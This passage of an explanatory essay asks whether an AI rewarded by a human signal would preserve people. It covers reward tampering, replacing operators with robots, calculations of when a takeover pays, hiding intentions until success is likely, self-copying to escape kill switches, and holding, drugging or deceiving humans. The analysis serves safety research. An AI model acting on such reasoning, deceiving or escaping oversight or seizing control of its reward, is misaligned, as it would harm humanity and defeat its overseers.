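Another reader pointed out that a switch works only on hardware that contains it. An AI might copy itself elsewhere, or persuade people to copy it, and anyone who could reliably prevent that would probably have solved the larger problem already. The author replied that cutting off 60% of a model's chips would immediately make it less capable, and asked how it would then copy itself. But an AI that planned ahead could make the copy before the switch fired. If the agent in the illustration counted a copy's reward as its own, a roughly 50% chance of getting a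 copy running elsewhere with its reward intact would make killing everyone as good for the agent as leaving people alone. The author concedes in the post that a superintelligence could get around any switch humans built, and recommends the switch only for the less capable systems that come before one.

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, describes a much broader scheme. Every computing device would contain a component that expects a regular "All-OK" signal. If the signal did not arrive, the component would put the device into a safe mode that keeps it working for its users but blocks the AI from returning. A copy of the AI on another machine would then depend on the signal as much as the original did. That would hold only while every device able to run the AI had a working component and only living people could send the signal.

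## Getting the signal without the humans

The fourth premise of the preservation argument is that no substitute is as good for the agent as a freely acting human, after counting the drawbacks of each. A continue signal begins with a human act, but the agent receives only a physical trace of it, such as a closed circuit or a line of text from a terminal. If something else leaves the same trace, the agent gets the same reward.

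### The robot operator

In *Corrigibility thoughts II*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) imagined an operator who watches an AI and presses a button under the right circumstances. The designers define a correction as a physical event, which could be the button press or the charge it sends down a wire. Armstrong pointed out that the AI could replace the operator with a robot, or just with a second wire. If the definition leaves out the operator, the AI is indifferent between a human and a robot that does the same thing.

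An AI with the goal of protecting its shutdown circuit might have a reason to kill the operator, because people can tamper with circuits. If the design requires a button press, a machine could press it instead. Protecting the circuit includes protecting the operator only if the designers define the circuit to include the operator.

The agent from the earlier examples has an expected return of about 50 with people, who might withdraw the continue signal, and would have one of 100 with a robot that never stops pressing the button. Designers want a human at the button because a human can refuse to press it, but the possibility of refusal also makes a human a less reliable source of reward than the robot.

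Armstrong's remedy was to define the operator properly. One reader replied that this is a very general problem in AI safety, because it is hard to tell an algorithm which part of the real world its designers mean. A reward that requires a living human has to detect one, perhaps with a fingerprint reader or a camera. Each detector responds to a measurement, as the Waterfall train's pedal responded to pressure, so the agent can look for something else that produces the same measurement. Better detectors make a substitute harder to find, but the agent might still come to treat the detector's output, rather than the human, as what it needs.

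### Reward from the world or from the sensor

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with how it receives its reward. Their main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The example assumes that the number on the box is correct, which sets aside the problem of choosing the wrong measure.

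The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, because nobody can write it a complete model of the real world. Its experience supports at least two explanations: the reward equals the number on the box (the "distal" model), or it equals the number the camera records (the "proximal" model). Cohen explains in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that both models fit the past equally well because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

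The agent can test which model is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. But no observation can refute the idea that the reward was always about the signal itself, because the agent observes its reward only through the sensor.

Once it accepts the proximal model, the agent maximises its return by keeping a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. One of the podcast's hosts objected that an agent clever enough to take over the world could more easily alter its own code. Cohen answered that an agent that only altered its code would expect people to notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. To keep collecting the highest reward, it also has to stop people from interfering.

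The agent would never finish this task, since it could always use more energy to reduce the remaining risks. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that people would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and that if the agent won, people would have none left to live on.

The same reasoning applies when a person at a key replaces the magic box. In the distal model, the agent earns reward when a living person chooses to press the key, while in the proximal model it earns reward whenever the circuit closes. The agent can test which model is right by bridging the circuit for one step while nobody is touching the key. If the reward arrives, the agent has found a substitute for the person and only has to weigh the effort and risk of using it permanently.

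### The six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition. For each assumption, he estimates the chance that it fails for at least a certain share of very advanced agents. He deliberately made these estimates optimistic about human survival, and they apply to agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the assumptions.

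| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human. | An agent that never asks where its reward comes from | 10% chance of failing for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | An agent whose behaviour stays close to a model of what people would do | 40% chance for at least 40% |
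| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model. | A chess program that has only ever seen chess boards | 25% chance for at least 35% |
| 4. Testing the two models costs it little. | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards | 30% chance for at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. | An agent sealed in a room with its operator | 15% chance for at least 10% |
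| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. | An agent that people can still outwit | 5% chance for at least 1% |

These are one researcher's guesses. He considers the second, third and fourth assumptions the most likely to fail widely. He gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent in this group would violate at least one assumption. Critics of the first assumption doubt that training on reward produces an agent that pursues reward at all. Cohen replies that an agent can't excel at unfamiliar tasks without working out what earns reward.

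Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's surroundings. For a program that has seen only chess, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory involving Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen accepts that such a program would probably never consider the second theory. He expects economically useful agents to be different, because they need a detailed model of the real world anyway, and including their own sensors adds little to it.

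One of the podcast's hosts suggested training this bias into the agent. During training, people could hold up paper with numbers on it in front of the camera and press a button to signal that those numbers don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would need only a small change, so that reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He thought that repeated tricks might eventually make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and that the idea deserved research.

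The fourth assumption depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Suppose the box shows 0.5 at every step, and a sheet of paper would show 1. If the proximal model is right and nobody interferes, holding up the paper gains the agent 0.5 per step from then on, which is worth 50 at γ = 0.99. Suppose also that if the distal model is right, the agent loses one reward of 0.5 by trying. The test is then worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above about 1%. This threshold rises to about 9% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 0, so an agent that gives little weight to later rewards may never run the test.

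Developers could also stop showing the agent its rewards, which would leave it nothing to test. Cohen thinks few would do this without a special reason, because an agent that keeps learning is more useful. Keeping an agent's behaviour close to a model of human behaviour could break the second assumption, but he expects this technique to lose much of its usefulness once reinforcement learning generally outperforms people.

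Another AI could guard the control and make a takeover less likely to succeed. Cohen doubts that this would help if the guard is also a reward maximiser capable of the same reasoning. The first agent could offer to secure maximum reward for both, and the guard would have no reason to refuse. When the hosts suggested giving two agents directly opposed goals, he called the arrangement unstable because either might gain an advantage, for example by convincing people that the other agent meant to harm them.

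### When a takeover pays

A substitute that works perfectly once installed may still be a bad choice if installing it is dangerous. Suppose the agent plans to seize the control and attach an automatic presser. It collects 1 for the current step whatever happens. If the takeover succeeds, which has probability q, it earns 1 at every later step, worth another 99. If the takeover fails, people halt the agent and it earns nothing more. The plan's expected return is therefore

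1 + 99q.

Leaving people in charge is worth about 50 to the agent, so the takeover is the better plan once its chance of success, q, exceeds about 0.50. Without a substitute for the human signal, removing people was worth only 1, however easily the agent could do it.

If people halt the agent more often, it needs a smaller chance of success. With a 10% chance at each step that they halt it for good, leaving them in charge is worth only about 9, and the threshold falls to about 0.08. With a 0.1% chance, leaving them in charge is worth about 91, and the threshold rises to about 0.91. The discount factor matters as well:

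| Chance per step that people halt the agent | Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.99 | Threshold at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The threshold is close to one half whenever the chance of a halt equals 1 − γ. An agent that plans much further ahead than people are likely to let it run will accept poor odds, because it expects to lose most of its future reward anyway.

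Stricter human control therefore weakens the agent's reason to keep its controllers, but this applies only to halts the agent can't avoid. If it can reliably avoid them by behaving well, the threshold is close to 1.

Strict control may also make a takeover harder. At γ = 0.99, a new safety regime that raises the chance of a halt from 1% to 10% per step can still deter the agent if it also reduces the chance of a successful takeover to less than 8%. A worse substitute for the human presser also makes a takeover less attractive. If an automatic presser gives the agent a reward of only 0.6 per step, the chance of success above which the agent prefers a takeover rises from 0.50 to about 0.83 at a 1% halting risk. At a 0.1% risk with the same presser, even a takeover certain to succeed is worse for the agent than leaving people in charge.

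*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint about human override in general, also treats the agent as comparing what it would lose under each option. Clark argues that the possibility of an override lowers the expected value of almost any goal for an agent that regards the goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction. The agent might respond by removing the people who hold the veto, obeying them, influencing them or making itself indispensable, depending on which loses it the least. Clark recommends keeping the veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade", which in the example means that an agent that behaves well is unlikely to be halted and one that attempts a takeover is unlikely to succeed.

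### Waiting for a plan that works

The agent's chance of success may grow as it gains skills and resources, so it also has to choose when to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors note that an agent would probably have no opportunity to tamper with its reward during training, because people would be watching closely. It might still work out later that every reward it ever received had involved a high value in some memory location. That would require a good understanding of computers and machine learning.

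The agent would then have two reasons to wait. People might shut it down if they discovered the tampering, so Bengio and his co-authors expect it to hold back until it has a workable plan for taking over. It would also need electricity and replacement parts for as long as it wanted reward, which could mean controlling much of the economy's infrastructure. While it waited, it would hide its intentions and gather power, and it might earn reward in the intended way only to avoid suspicion.

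Suppose the agent in the example has a 60% chance of a successful takeover now and will have a 90% chance in ten steps. Acting now is worth about 60. If people have a 1% chance of halting it at each step, waiting is worth about 83, so it waits. If they have a 10% chance, waiting is worth only about 35, so it acts at once. Stricter control makes this agent reveal itself earlier, when it is more likely to fail, but it still succeeds more often than not. Under the more lenient control, people would learn nothing from ten steps of good behaviour about what the agent plans to do next.

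The paper also points out that an AI would rely on people for physical work until robots became as dexterous and common as humans. This would give it a reason to keep people alive whether or not they send its reward. But the reason applies only to the people who do this work, such as maintaining power stations and making computer chips, and they may not be the people at the control. It also ends when machines can do their work.

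The evidence for this behaviour is mostly theoretical. Bengio and his co-authors cite experiments in which leading AI models showed weak forms of reward tampering in scenarios that researchers had set up for the purpose. Those experiments suggest that models can interfere with a reward process given the opportunity, but they don't show a model waiting to interfere until nobody could stop it.

### Designs meant to remove the incentive

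Researchers have proposed agents that would gain nothing by tampering. A reward function is often a program that turns information about the world into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, distinguishes changing this program from feeding it misleading information. It compares changing the program to a 1954 experiment in which researchers placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

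*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes current-RF (reward function) optimization as a remedy for the first problem. The agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, even if the plan it is considering would replace that function.

Suppose the agent in the example could kill its operator and rewrite its reward function so that it always returned 1. An ordinary reward maximiser would value this plan at 100. Under current-RF optimization, the agent evaluates the plan with its current reward function, which returns 0 when nobody presses the key. The plan is then worth only 1, for the current step, so the agent does better by leaving the operator alone.

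But this doesn't solve the problem of the robot operator. If the present function checks only whether something has pressed the key, a robot arm earns the full score, and killing the operator is worth 100 again. Cohen raises the same objection in general terms: the agent would build helpers to secure whatever observations its current function scores highest. Everitt and his colleagues offer a remedy for misleading information, but Cohen considers it unworkable in general because he says it requires the agent to know its environment, so designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

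Cohen also doubts that the first problem would arise for an agent that plans with a model of the world, because an agent given the reward function directly has no need to model it as something it could change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* takes the danger more seriously, arguing that people can easily see how such exploits would increase reward, so an advanced system could too. Even where current-RF optimization works, it may give the agent a reason to prevent its designers from correcting the reward function, because the agent judges the future by its present function. Omohundro's argument about "drives" would predict this.

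Counterfactual evaluation is meant to remove the incentive by considering what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In one version, people tell the agent how good the world would be after a given history of its actions and observations. Cohen objects that people couldn't judge such histories reliably, because a long series of actions might secretly launch another powerful program while all the agent's observations looked normal.

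Another version makes the reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) contains a formal result about an agent that switches between two reward functions in this way. The agent maximises one function if the event is certain to happen whatever it does, and the other if the event is certain not to happen.

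Suppose the event is a person's decision to press the key, and the agent's reward depends on what that person would have decided if the agent had left them alone. This removes the agent's motive to replace the person with a robot, but it also removes the motive to keep them alive, because killing them doesn't change what they would have decided.

Cohen is more hopeful about a version that Everitt proposed in his 2018 thesis. This agent uses rewards only as evidence about its goal. It works out which rewards it would have seen under a fixed policy that people know to be safe, and judges all its plans by the beliefs it would have formed from them. A safe policy never puts a sheet of paper in front of the camera or bridges the circuit, so the agent never treats the result of such a test as evidence and keeps giving some weight to both the distal and the proximal model.

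Cohen considers this the most likely of the similar proposals he reviews to work as intended, though an exact version may take too much computation. It also limits what the agent can learn about its goal, because the agent permanently loses some of that information once it departs from the safe policy to do something useful.

Nobody knows how much weight such an agent would give each model. In the running example, suppose the agent is certain to succeed in killing everyone and attaching an automatic presser. This plan is worth 100 if the agent's reward comes from the closed circuit and 1 if it comes from living people. The agent prefers to leave people in charge only if it gives a probability above about one half to its reward coming from living people.

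Cohen expects a capable agent to avoid this choice by pursuing both possible goals at once. With the magic box, it would guard a sheet of paper showing a 1 and also try to improve the world to raise the number on the box. With the key, it could attach the automatic presser and also keep somebody alive to press the key. That person's freedom to stop would depend on whether the agent's distal model included that freedom or only the key press.

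## Which humans would be kept, and for how long

If designers rule out every machine that could send the signal, the agent earns reward only when a living person presses the key. Killing everyone would then lower its return from about 50 to 1. But it could still keep a few people alive and let the rest die, or keep everyone alive and change what they want. The fourth premise treats a captive or drugged person as a substitute, like a machine, because that person doesn't act freely.

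### One operator

If a single press earns the full reward, the agent needs only one human operator at a time. Its discount factor determines how far ahead it values having one. Suppose each step lasts a day and a healthy operator has 50 years to live. To an agent with γ = 0.99, all the reward it could earn after those 50 years is worth less than 10⁻⁷⁷ today, so it would let the rest of humanity die for almost any gain. As the operator grew old, the agent would start to value having a successor, but only a year or so ahead, far too late to raise one.

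An agent with γ = 0.99999 would value an endless stream of reward at 100,000. The operator's 50 years would supply only about 17% of that, and the rest would have to come from people not yet born. This agent has a reason to keep enough people alive to have children, so in this case the survival of the species depends on the agent looking decades ahead.

### Captives

A small community could supply pressers for centuries, and the agent would have a reason to hold its members captive. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes the general concern that an agent whose reward depends on a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get that reward. Captives have fewer ways to refuse than free people, but they could still go on hunger strike or sabotage the key, so the agent would do better if they never wanted to refuse.

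### Approval by surgery, drugs or deception

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later saw that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness, as he explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015). In one of his illustrations, an AI first earns its reward by helping a person, then operates on that person's brain so that the reward comes whether it helps or not.

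Besides surgery, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) lists propaganda and drug injections as methods. It also points out that a milder form may already exist, in which a machine learning system shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

The agent could deceive its operators without altering their bodies. If it showed them false reports of good work, they would keep pressing the key without being forced. A whole population might live normally this way, but they would be approving of a world that didn't exist. They might also discover the truth, and the agent could remove that risk with drugs or surgery.

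Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to his book, explains that the AI does what people ask, but the best way to do it turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses Bostrom's attempts to repair this goal. If the designers forbid the AI to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on.

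Designers would have the same problem if they wrote rules to protect the operator at the key. If a rule stopped the AI from drugging the operator, it could still use surgery, and if the rule covered both, it could still lie to the operator.

Bostrom also considered how long good behaviour would last. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money, and it gets better at both as it grows more capable. Eventually it can implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain to produce happiness directly. Until then, the sponsor sees only improving performance and has no warning of the change.

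Hibbard's remedy is to judge the future by the values people hold now. His agent learns a detailed model of each person, shows the modelled person a possible future, and asks for a score between 0 and 1. Operating on someone's brain next year would not raise the score, because it comes from a model of that person as they are today. The remedy replaces the reward signal instead of protecting it, since the approval people express later no longer counts.

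Hibbard also had to decide whose scores to count, and he chose to count each dead person as 0. Suppose 90 people score their future at 0.9 and ten score theirs at 0.1, for an average of 0.82. Under Hibbard's rule, killing the ten dissatisfied people lowers the average to 0.81, whereas leaving the dead out of the average would raise it to 0.90. He also kept the list of people fixed while the agent evaluates its plans, so that the agent would gain nothing by creating new people who were easier to please.

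If the agent is rewarded when people press a key, whom it has reason to keep alive depends on how the presses are counted. If its reward is the share of living people who press, it gains by killing those who refuse. If its reward is the total number of presses, it gains by producing as many people willing to press as it can. If its reward is the share of a fixed list of people who press, every death on the list lowers its reward, so it has a reason to keep everyone on the list alive. None of these rules gives it a reason to let people refuse.

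### A free population

People who can refuse are worth less to the agent than people who can't. The chances in this table are invented, and γ is 0.99:

| Who sends the signal | Chance per step that the signal ends for good | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| One captive operator | 0.5% | 67 |
| A small captive group | 0.1% | 91 |
| A drugged or deceived group | 0.01% | 99 |
| A free population | 1% | 50 |

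The ranking doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the signal has a chance h of ending at each step, the expected return is

1/(1 − γ(1 − h)),

which falls as h rises for any γ above 0. Whenever free people sometimes say stop, and people under the agent's control do so less often, the agent prefers control, provided that control is cheap and safe enough to establish. Brief refusals have the same effect. If free people withhold a single reward on 1% of steps without halting the agent, they are worth 99 to it, while captives who never refuse are worth 100.

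If free people have a 1% chance of halting the agent at each step, it could give up almost half its reward to control them with guards, or with drugs that make refusal impossible, and still do better than by leaving them free. With a smaller chance of a halt, it could give up less. If people would halt the agent after a failed attempt to take control, seizing the captive group in the table is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 55%.

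The AI could lower the chance of a halt, even to zero, by behaving well, but it might then have to give up plans that free people would veto and controlled people would not.

### Survival without control of the future

The conclusion of the preservation argument is only that humans survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from two other permanent losses. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may remain alive and prosperous, but humanity loses any meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it.

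An agent that kept one operator alive would delay human extinction only until that person died. One that kept a captive or drugged community might prevent extinction indefinitely, but it would permanently disempower humanity. A deceived population could be in the same position without knowing it. All six premises of the preservation argument are compatible with people keeping control of their future, but the agent could expect more reward from taking that control away.

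People might also lose control without force or lies. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that this could happen even if an AI's reward matched a person's true interests exactly. The AI's recommendations could gradually change what the person wants, leaving them with less control over their later choices.

### Needing people for repairs

An AI may also depend on people to repair its machines. Neyer, who had worked on supporting Google's data centre hardware, argued this in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, a 2022 entry for a prize from the philanthropic Future Fund. Neyer thought that if somebody built advanced AI by 2070, there was about a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through losing control of it, rather than the 15% Neyer was disputing.

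Neyer argued that computers break constantly and that most people never see the repairs. Every part of the AI would eventually fail, and suddenly killing everyone would destroy the supply chains that provide spare parts. Replacing people with machines would take a long time and might not make economic sense, since people copy and repair themselves and are made of common materials. Because nobody can predict a chaotic world perfectly, an AI might also keep humans as insurance, since they are a form of intelligence vulnerable to different disasters than it is.

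Neyer proposed treating a fully automated data centre that could keep running without the global supply chain as an early warning sign. Until one exists, how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power plants need human attention is a rough measure of the risk an AI would take by killing people.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to an earlier version of the argument, thought it worked against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". Neyer answered that a gradual change might turn people into healthier, longer-lived hybrids of human and machine, and that this would not be a disaster. A commenter asked why the AI would replace us with better versions of ourselves instead of with robots that obeyed it.

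Another commenter argued that the AI would need people for only a short time. It could run for perhaps a decade without maintenance if it kept many spare copies of its data and left some drives switched off until it needed them. The parts that fail first are mostly fans, capacitors and spinning disks, while the silicon chips, which are the hardest to make, last longer.

The share of an agent's return that comes from the next decade again depends on the discount factor. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, ten years of running supply practically all of the return, so an agent that needs people only for repairs would have no reason to keep anyone once it had a ten-year stock of spare parts. At γ = 0.9999, those years supply only about 31%, so the agent would still have a reason to keep people unless it also expected its own factories and repair robots to be ready before the parts ran out.

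The 2023 post *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* compares an AI's relationship with humans to farming. People need protein, so they breed and feed cows, pigs and chickens instead of hunting them to extinction. An AI that needs electricity and electronic components would likewise look after the people who provide them. The post acknowledges that this care might involve ignoring privacy laws and restricting people for reasons they didn't understand.

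One commenter replied that farmers grind up male chicks at birth because they can't lay eggs, and breed turkeys so heavy that they can't stand. An AI might similarly breed people clever enough to repair it but not clever enough to fight it. The commenter also thought free humans would threaten any AI that kept them, and doubted that their usefulness would justify the risk once robots could do the repairs.

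An AI that needs repairs has a reason to keep civilisation working until robots can replace human workers, because mines, chip factories and power stations require many skilled people who can travel, communicate and solve problems. An AI that needs a signal only humans can send will still need humans however good its robots become, but a few captives are enough. An AI with both needs might preserve the economy until its robots were ready, then keep only the people who send the signal.

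### Many AIs that depend on the same people

The analysis so far assumes a single agent, which bears the whole loss if people die. Lo and Zhao (2026) instead model many competing AI systems in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated November. These systems don't plan. They form lineages, such as families of models trained with the same recipe, and the lineages that reproduce fastest become the most common.

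Each generation has a chance p of a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, that hits every copy in a lineage at once. In normal times a copy can use all its resources to replicate itself, or devote a fraction c of them to serving humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. After a shock, people help a damaged copy recover with probability s if it is aligned and 1 − s if it is self-directed.

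Aligned behaviour slows a lineage's growth in normal times but works as insurance against shocks. If people offer help only after shocks, the share of aligned behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1),

where a is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what human help provides. (A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.)

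Suppose shocks hit 2% of generations, aligned behaviour uses 10% of a copy's resources, people always choose the right copies to help, and the lineage can't restore itself. The best share of aligned copies is then 0.02/0.10, or 20%. If people choose correctly only 95% of the time, the best share falls to about 15%, and below about 86% accuracy it is zero. If the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the best share is about 10% with perfect accuracy. If it can do so about a fifth as well, the best share is zero at any accuracy.

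Dependence on humans therefore isn't enough to favour AI that benefits them. If people help every copy equally, selection never favours aligned behaviour, even if it keeps alive the people on whom all the lineages rely, because the lineage that protects them uses its own resources while its competitors share the benefit. Planning agents could face the same problem. If a thousand of them earned their reward from the same group of pressers, each might leave the work of protecting that group to the others. Giving each agent its own operator would reduce this problem.

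Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which the incentive could disappear. A lineage may invest in repairing itself, and it abandons aligned behaviour altogether once self-repair gives more protection for the same resources. The number of AIs may grow until a limited supply of human help provides little to each. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefits.

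Humans can need more aligned behaviour to survive than selection favours. By assumption, aligned copies in the model help the human population grow, self-directed copies make it shrink, and both effects get stronger as the number of AIs per person rises. In one pair of simulations, AIs could partly restore themselves and only the timing of the shocks differed. With five shocks in the first human generation, people later flourished, but with one shock, the AIs multiplied faster and the human population declined towards zero. Within ten human generations, aligned behaviour reached the level people needed in 52% of 1,000 runs.

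The result is more hopeful when AIs can't restore themselves at all and human help disappears as the human population shrinks. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then can't dwindle to zero, as long as the AIs' influence on its growth has an upper limit. As people become fewer, they can restore fewer AIs after each shock, so the AI population collapses and does less harm to people. But this protects people only after their numbers have fallen, and the model doesn't include AIs that foresee the problem and build their own repair systems, or AIs that take captives. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

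### What it would cost to spare everyone

The sixth premise requires the agent's reason for keeping people to outweigh its reasons for removing them. Nate Soares gives several reasons for removal in *But why would the AI kill us?*, but he is writing about an AI that is completely indifferent to people.

Such an AI could use the energy stored in living things to work faster. It could also capture the sun's energy, which would freeze the Earth. Soares argues that the far greater energy in space would not spare the Earth, because the AI can take both. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Trade would not protect humans either once the AI could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

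A commenter whom others in the thread call Paul replied that Soares should compare quantities. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and guarding against human interference would also take very little of a powerful AI's resources. Because the AI would give up so little by letting people live, even a slight preference about whether they lived could decide whether it spared them. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment.

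Paul still thought that an AI takeover would be dangerous. He put the chance that it would kill billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%. He thought the most likely cause of those deaths was a war between AIs, in which gaining a few days could matter a lot. Relatively weak AIs might also kill many people because they had no easier way to make people harmless.

Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. He accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he would still count replacing us with an improved copy as killing us. Another commenter first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. All these figures are personal guesses.

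Soares's indifferent AI loses nothing by killing people, whereas an agent that only humans can reward would lose a great deal by killing the last of them. That doesn't explain why it would keep the other eight billion, though they might be useful as spare pressers. Suppose the agent already holds a captive group that almost never fails, so its return at γ = 0.99 is close to 100, and that keeping everyone else alive would use a billionth of its reward. That would lower its return by 0.0000001. Keeping them would be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of losing the signal by more than about one in a hundred billion per step.

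But if keeping the others alive raised that chance by even a tiny amount, because they might free the captives or build a rival AI, the agent would do better to let them die. Nobody can estimate risks that small, so the small loss from sparing people doesn't settle whether a signal-dependent agent would spare most of them. If it also gave them back the power to refuse, with a 1% chance per step of a permanent halt, it would lose about half its return, roughly 500 million times what it would lose by keeping them alive.

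## Whether training on the signal produces an agent that pursues it

The calculations so far assume the first premise of the preservation argument. They describe an agent that chooses whatever gives it the highest expected return, as AIXI does by definition. By contrast, developers who train a neural network with rewards let it act, use the rewards to adjust it, and then have to find out what the adjusted network pursues.

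### What a reward does during training

Suppose a robot is equally likely to put a piece of litter in a bin or walk past it. Its network holds a score for each action, and both scores start at 0. The robot uses the bin, and its trainer presses a button that delivers a reward of 1. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, then changes the scores by

learning rate × reward × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely).

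With a learning rate of 1, the score for using the bin rises to 0.5 and the score for walking past falls to −0.5. The robot will now use the bin with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A second rewarded attempt raises this to about 82%.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. In a large network, credit assignment strengthens the internal computations that produced the rewarded action, such as recognising litter and steering towards the bin. The reward is only a multiplier in the training formula, and the robot need never observe it. If the trainer goes home and nobody presses the button, the robot still uses the bin 82% of the time. Further training without button presses wouldn't change that, because each adjustment would be multiplied by a reward of 0.

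### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that many researchers confuse training an agent on reward with giving it a goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He expects training to produce few such agents.

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It doesn't create thoughts about reward, but if the person had already been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, it would have strengthened those thoughts too. Turner accepts that somebody could come to care about reward in this way.

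He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". The litter robot might discover that pressing its trainer's button would make it more likely to press the button again and less interested in litter. A robot that cares about litter has no reason to want those changes.

Turner argues that although training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people mostly pursue other things.

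Mathematicians have also proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner objects that these proofs don't apply to real agents, which can't explore as thoroughly as the proofs assume because trying every action at least once would soon destroy them.

Turner's argument has limits, some of which he states. In a later note he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't use a model of the world to plan. He makes an exception for AIXI, which he agrees would kill people and take over its reward, but he doubts that real systems will resemble it. He also hadn't worked out what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may already reason about reward, and further training could strengthen that reasoning. *When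 is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, notes that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

### A system that cares about neither the signal nor its senders

If Turner is right, a system trained with a human signal may end up not caring about the signal or the people who send it. It could still gain by removing those people, because the calculation requires only that the agent value something it can't get while it is off. If the litter robot values each step of tidying as much as the earlier agent valued each reward, escaping the risk of a halt doubles the value it can expect.

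The robot may have another reason to interfere. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want to control its reward button to stop people from changing its values. He classed this as seeking power rather than reward. A trained system could therefore treat the people at the button as a threat to its goals even if they give it nothing it wants.

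If the robot's motors ran only while people kept sending a continue signal, however, it would have a reason to keep those people alive even though it cares nothing for reward, because it can't tidy without power. So even if the preservation argument's first premise is false, the argument can still hold when the signal keeps the machine running and the system plans ahead for some goal that requires it to run, but it fails when the signal only delivers reward.

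### A button the agent can see

*Reward button alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that designers could deliberately make an agent want people to press a button. Unlike the litter robot, the agents Byrnes has in mind use a model of the world to make plans and a learned "value function" to estimate how good each plan's results would be.

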